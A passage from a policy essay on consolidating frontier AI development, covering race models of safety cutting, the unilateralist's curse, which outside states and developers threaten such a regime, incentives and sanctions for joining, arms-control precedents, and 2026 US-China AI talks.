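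Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds x to the chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when the benefit and the cost are equal:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

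If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from taking less care.

Knowledge of rivals can make this worse. When all capabilities are public, the best team sees how close the second-best team is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. These are the model's risks when losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) and capability varies over twice the range of safety (μ = 2):

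| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

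Armstrong and colleagues model only one critical attempt, so their analysis covers how rivals affect p but not the danger from repeated attempts. A merger could reduce both p and that danger.

In most newer models, more competitors mean more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize but share the danger of a catastrophe. Each company counts only its own share of the extra danger its speed creates. The model holds total danger at a given speed constant as companies join, so any increase in risk comes from faster research. The modeled risk is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

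In this model, if one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only partly, and risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule binding all three would cut it to 6 percent, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can help in some circumstances but not all.

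Other models leave more room for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Disaster is possible only when AI gets ahead of safety research. The companies always race if the danger is low, may race or hold back if it is moderate, and have no reason to race if it is high enough. Letting companies adjust their speed seems more realistic than having them choose a safety level once, but the model still requires them to understand the danger.

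Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2013 model about secrecy. If companies can hide their progress for a while, each can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to maintain. The teams in the 2013 model cannot respond to each other, so they use information about rivals only to judge how much safety they can cut. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to a consolidation regime, because outsiders would have years to react.

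Outsiders may make the merged project less careful. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers companies that remain exposed to danger after they stop advancing. If that background danger is already severe, they have less future to protect, so they lose less by taking a little more risk. The paper calls this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A merged project that can't remove the danger outsiders pose could reason the same way.

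There is a little direct evidence that people take more risks when they are losing. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Governments have more to lose than people playing a game, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. An outsider's p could therefore be higher than an insider's, and a merger that widened the gap could raise it further.

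*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead both countries to stop. In its model, the loser of a safe race keeps everything except the winner's advantage, so a small advantage isn't worth a large risk. Like most of these models, it has only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its two-player model leaves out smaller states and private developers.

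### When one optimist is enough

Some outsiders might go ahead without any wish to win, simply because they underestimate the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each could take some action alone, and each makes its own imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful and m is the chance that one agent mistakes it for a good idea, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

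1 − (1 − m)^N

This is the unilateralist's curse. One example is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits and hadn't, but their caution didn't matter once he did.

If the action's true value is −1 and each agent's error has a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 50 percent with four agents and 70 percent with seven.

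Merging five of the seven would leave three decision-makers and lower the chance that any of them wrongly goes ahead to 40 percent. The merged project might also judge better if it averaged its members' five independent estimates. It would then go ahead wrongly only about 1 percent of the time, but the total chance would still be 30 percent because either of the two outsiders could be too optimistic.

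Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share information, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. A treaty can make a group decision binding, but it restrains only those who accept it or whom others can stop.

The most common objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most others with access would probably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress. It adds that where the dangers are well known, as with weapons technology, well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

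In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but notes that laws and institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a single city is unlikely to start changing the world's climate against everyone else's wishes. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three categories.

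The curse probably describes a well-meaning private group or research institute better than a rival state. States and companies also act for power or profit, which the race models capture better. But the curse implies that a critical attempt could happen even if nobody gained from racing, which those models don't account for.

### Which outsiders matter most

A single outsider undoes a share of the benefit equal to its qp, if failures are independent and consolidation doesn't change its behavior. The table below gives rough values over about ten years, with p ranging from 10 percent, which Forethought considers an upper limit, to 75 percent, the figure in the AI Futures Project's example. Both figures describe AI development as a whole, so they are only loose bounds for one developer.

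| Outsider | Range for q | Basis for the range | Share of benefit undone | Middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 70–100% | Its companies are only months behind | 7–75% | 23% |
| Covert program | 10–40% | Half to twice a Plan A author's 20% estimate | 1–30% | 5% |
| Exempt military program | 1–20% | A guess; no known frontier training | 0.1–15% | 1% |
| Illicit developer | 0.1–5% | A guess; too few chips and researchers | 0.01–4% | 0.25% |

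The middle cases set p at 25 percent and q at 90, 20, 5 and 1 percent, from top to bottom. The 20 percent estimate for covert programs may overstate q because it includes programs that only come close enough to force a response. The estimate also assumes a deal with strong monitoring, and a weaker regime could face a greater threat.

In the middle case, the four outsiders together would undo 27 percent of the risk reduction. If the rival state joined the regime and kept its promises, the other three would undo about 6 percent. At these odds, about a hundred illicit groups would undo as much as one rival state.

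The rival's carelessness matters more than anything else in the table. With q at 90 percent, the rival undoes 9 percent of the benefit if its p is 10 percent and 68 percent if its p is 75 percent. Increasing a covert program's q from 10 to 40 percent, with p at 25 percent, increases the share it undoes only from 2.5 to 10 percent.

The rival's reaction to consolidation matters almost as much. The rival is already likely to reach critical capability, so speeding up can't raise that probability (q) much. Even if q rose to 100 percent, the risk from the rival would increase only from 22.5 to 25 percent. For the merger of five companies to do more harm than good, the risk if the rival reaches critical capability (p) would also have to rise from 25 to about 49 percent.

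An American merger may involve fewer than five companies, since Gul counts only three at the frontier. With three companies at the same 10 percent risk, a rise in the rival's p to about 37 percent would cancel the benefit. Merging fewer companies therefore leaves a government less room to provoke the rival.

A longer lead would help if the leader could use it to make the rival safe. Under the same 24-month assumption as before, a seven-month lead would lower the rival's risk from 22.5 to 16 percent, and a 14-month lead to 9 percent. A rival that sped up could shorten the lead and remove part of that protection, even if it remained just as careful.

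The ranking could change over time, because more groups will be able to afford a critical attempt if training keeps getting cheaper. A hundred capable illicit developers seem implausible today, but a regime that lasted for decades might face that many.

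## What could bring outside states into the regime?

A rival state near the frontier endangers a consolidation regime more than any other outsider, and it has the most to give up by joining. Chips, money and trade pressure could probably bring in most states without a frontier program. A near-frontier rival would want equal terms and would have to believe that its own project might end in disaster. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has promised in writing to limit what it builds.

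### When joining pays

A state gains by joining if

B + S + P > V

where B is the value of its share of the regime's benefits, S is the extra safety that its own joining brings it, P is the cost of the penalties it avoids and V is the expected value of building alone. V leaves out the danger of catastrophe, because S already counts it.

If everything a state would lose in an AI catastrophe is set at 100 points, each percentage-point cut in the risk is worth one point to it. In the middle case of the earlier risk estimates, a rival state has a 22.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the regime's own project has a 10 percent chance and the other outsiders together have about a 6 percent chance, the total risk is 35 percent if the rival builds alone and 16 percent if it stops. Joining is therefore worth 19 points of safety to the rival.

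The other numbers here are invented. Building alone gives the rival a 50 percent chance of gains worth 60 points. A state with no frontier program has a 1 percent chance of the same gains, but can also earn 2 points by hosting developers that the regime has shut out. Penalties would take 5 points from either state.

| | Near-frontier rival | State with no frontier program |
|---|---|---|
| Value of building alone (V) | 30 | 2.6 |
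| Safety gained by joining (S) | 19 | 0.2 |
| Share of benefits needed, with penalties | More than 6 | None |
| Share of benefits needed, without penalties | More than 11 | More than 2.4 |

A state with no AI program gets nearly all of the regime's safety benefits whether or not it joins, so warnings about superintelligence give it little reason to sign. A modest payment or penalty would be enough to persuade it.

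Safety is the rival's largest reason to join, but how much it counts depends on how dangerous the rival's leaders believe their own project is. If they put its chance of failure at 5 percent instead of 25, they would see only 4 points of added safety in joining, and the regime would have to offer them a share worth more than 21. Evidence that convinced them the danger was greater could do more to bring them in than a very generous offer.

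The condition also has to keep holding after a state has joined. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would keep the United States and China in a deal once both knew an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on hidden chips. Building alone would become much more valuable, while the benefits of membership would stay the same. The commenter suggested that both governments might fear misalignment enough to hold back even if each knew the other could cheat, but that is a demanding assumption.

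### Chips, money, shares and votes

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, is the best-known proposal for offering technology to outside states. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use their hold on the chip supply to stop nonmembers from undercutting them. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program to share civilian nuclear technology.

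The main objection, which that program also suggests, is that states can divert peaceful aid to forbidden uses. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Chips are just as easy to misuse, since the same hardware can run an approved model or train a forbidden one. Renting out computing power or access to models is safer because the supplier can cut it off, but a cautious government would value it less for the same reason.

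China's recent behavior suggests that chips alone would not persuade a near-frontier rival to join. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China is allowed to buy, while Chinese companies try to build their own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Chinese companies might order more of a better chip, but Beijing has already shown that it will give up some computing power for an independent supply.

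Money is easier than other benefits to share without also sharing AI capabilities. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to matter to the world economy. A treaty could direct such payments to states that accept restraint. But a state would give up its own program now in return for a share of profits that may never come, and the companies' home government could later tax those profits away or forbid the payments.

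*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) imagines an American company, "AGI Corp", that would sell shares to people and governments anywhere, including rivals of the United States. One country might hold up to 20 percent. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell. Foreign ownership is meant to make that promise harder to break, because powerful shareholders around the world would have a reason to defend the company's property rights. Bostrom hopes that a rival with a stake in the leading project would be less eager to race against it.

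One version of the plan gives countries a direct incentive to join. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with extra votes. In Bostrom's illustration, the three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Founders and other key parties could get the most powerful class. If that class made up 1 percent of all shares and the middle class 9 percent, holders of the most powerful class would have about 85 percent of the votes. A rival could therefore own a large part of the company but have almost no say in it.

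The harder problem is that the American government would keep the power to regulate the company or stop its work. Bostrom suggests spreading data centers across several countries, which could seize them if Washington broke its word. But shares are a claim on profits, which would not be enough for a government that fears military defeat. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its foreign reserves, so Beijing has reason to doubt that it would keep its property abroad in a serious conflict.

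A formal vote would address that fear more directly. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggest Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for an international AGI project. Members voted in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States about 61 percent of the vote. Later rules capped any member's share at 40 percent. American allies accepted the arrangement because they got a working satellite network and a growing say in running it. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might well do the same if the United States offered it a minority vote.

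Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the first two seats on an executive council, then add other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could have a better claim to a seat than many larger countries. A small council can change the rules quickly, but each state it leaves out needs some other reason to obey them.

Plan A would also offer physical security by placing data centers near the other party, which could then destroy them more easily if the deal broke down. This guarantee does not depend on trusting promises. However, a government could copy the model weights elsewhere before breaking the deal, and chips within easy reach might tempt the other side to strike first in a crisis.

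### What penalties can add

The MIRI draft starts with inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that still refuse would face visa bans as well as the chip embargo, sanctions and threatened disruption. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. That seems plausible, because most countries import all their advanced chips and trade heavily with both powers.

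Penalties would work less well against the United States or China. China, for example, can make sanctions expensive for the country that imposes them. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that factories worldwide need for magnets and electronics. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and within three weeks the two governments had agreed to suspend their latest measures.

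Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work in general. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged them at least partly successful in about a third of the cases they studied, most of them from the 20th century. The political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 of the successes claimed in an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five. Sanctions also tend to be more effective as threats, because a state that expects to give in has reason to do so before they are imposed.

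Denying a state chips encourages it to develop its own supply, as China is doing. Once it has that supply, the threat of denial is much weaker. A regime should therefore offer to lift the controls in return for specific limits while the state still wants the chips. Threats of force are credible mainly against states without nuclear weapons, and those states are rarely near the AI frontier.

The draft gives a Chinese government that doubts the danger little reason to join. Scher and colleagues expect governments to join once they understand the risks, and they note that fear of mass unemployment, misuse or instability could also justify a halt. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. The US government, too, would have to decide that joining was worth more than building alone.

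### Why three earlier agreements turned out differently

Governments have tried similar bargains before, with very different results.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What joiners gave up | Independent nuclear programs | Nuclear weapons | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
| What they got | A promise of American disarmament later | Civilian nuclear technology | Money and extra time to switch |
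| Main penalty | Punishment that no state could veto | Limits on nuclear trade | Limits on trade in the chemicals |
| Main holdouts | Soviet Union | India, Pakistan and Israel | None today |

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. It could inspect any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were in place.

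The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The order of the steps explains much of this failure. Moscow would have had to open its territory and give up its program while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. The Soviet crash program was already ten months old and likely to succeed, so building a bomb alone looked worthwhile. Fairer terms might not have been enough, because Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway. But an American AI project that asked China to stop first would repeat the mistake. Plan A and the MIRI draft avoid it by restricting both countries at the same time.

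The Non-Proliferation Treaty was more attractive to states that had little prospect of getting a bomb or little need for one. They promised to accept inspections and not to build nuclear weapons. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

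Technology was only part of the reason states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of the states that could have built a bomb had American protection and risked losing it if they did. South Korea, for example, had a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, but ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure that put their alliance at risk. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Each faced an enemy that it thought only its own bomb could deter. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003.

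The treaty's rewards also became less exclusive. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although India had tested nuclear weapons and still refused to sign the treaty. An AI regime that offered its rewards to a state with a forbidden program would give its own members a reason to reconsider their commitments.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three, and every UN member state takes part. It gave developing countries with low consumption up to ten more years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay those countries' extra costs. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and was to get another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within about two years. Members also stopped importing the chemicals it controls from nonmembers, and later stopped exporting to them.

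The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), attributes much of the success to these trade limits. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, which made staying out more costly. It also helped that chemical companies were developing substitutes and that, for rich countries, the expected benefits of action far exceeded the cost.

A chip embargo could have a similar effect on states without frontier programs. The comparison is weaker for a near-frontier rival, because nobody gained a military advantage by making refrigerants and there is no safe substitute for superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol could also survive some cheating, but an AI regime might not recover from a hidden critical attempt. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China.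 Emissions then fell again, and the ozone layer continued to recover.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November. Their May talks in Beijing covered AI guardrails but ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September, US and Chinese officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

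Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the clearest written commitment so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House published nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence". The agreement has no provisions for limiting training or inspecting data centers.

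CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel could be useful if a model escaped control in one country and spread to the other. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

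Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

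The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published an understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

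Even a written version of Bessent's account would cover how armies use AI but not who builds it. Washington also hasn't used chips as an inducement. It tightened its rules on remote computing just before the Shenzhen meeting and did not publicly offer to relax them in exchange for limits on Chinese AI development. Holding the AI dialogue within trade consultations could make such an exchange easier, but a tariff dispute could also stop it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

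Both governments are also courting other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organization would appeal to developing countries by offering them access to technology and a voice. A consolidation regime would have to offer them much the same, but Li's proposal did not ask members to give up frontier development.

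The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. The group aims to secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips and to rely less on rivals for them. A regime could build on it, because its members include several countries whose cooperation a chip embargo would require. A separate American program promotes exports of complete AI systems, from chips to models. As long as both powers offer technology without asking for limits on frontier training, a state with no program of its own has little reason to accept such limits.
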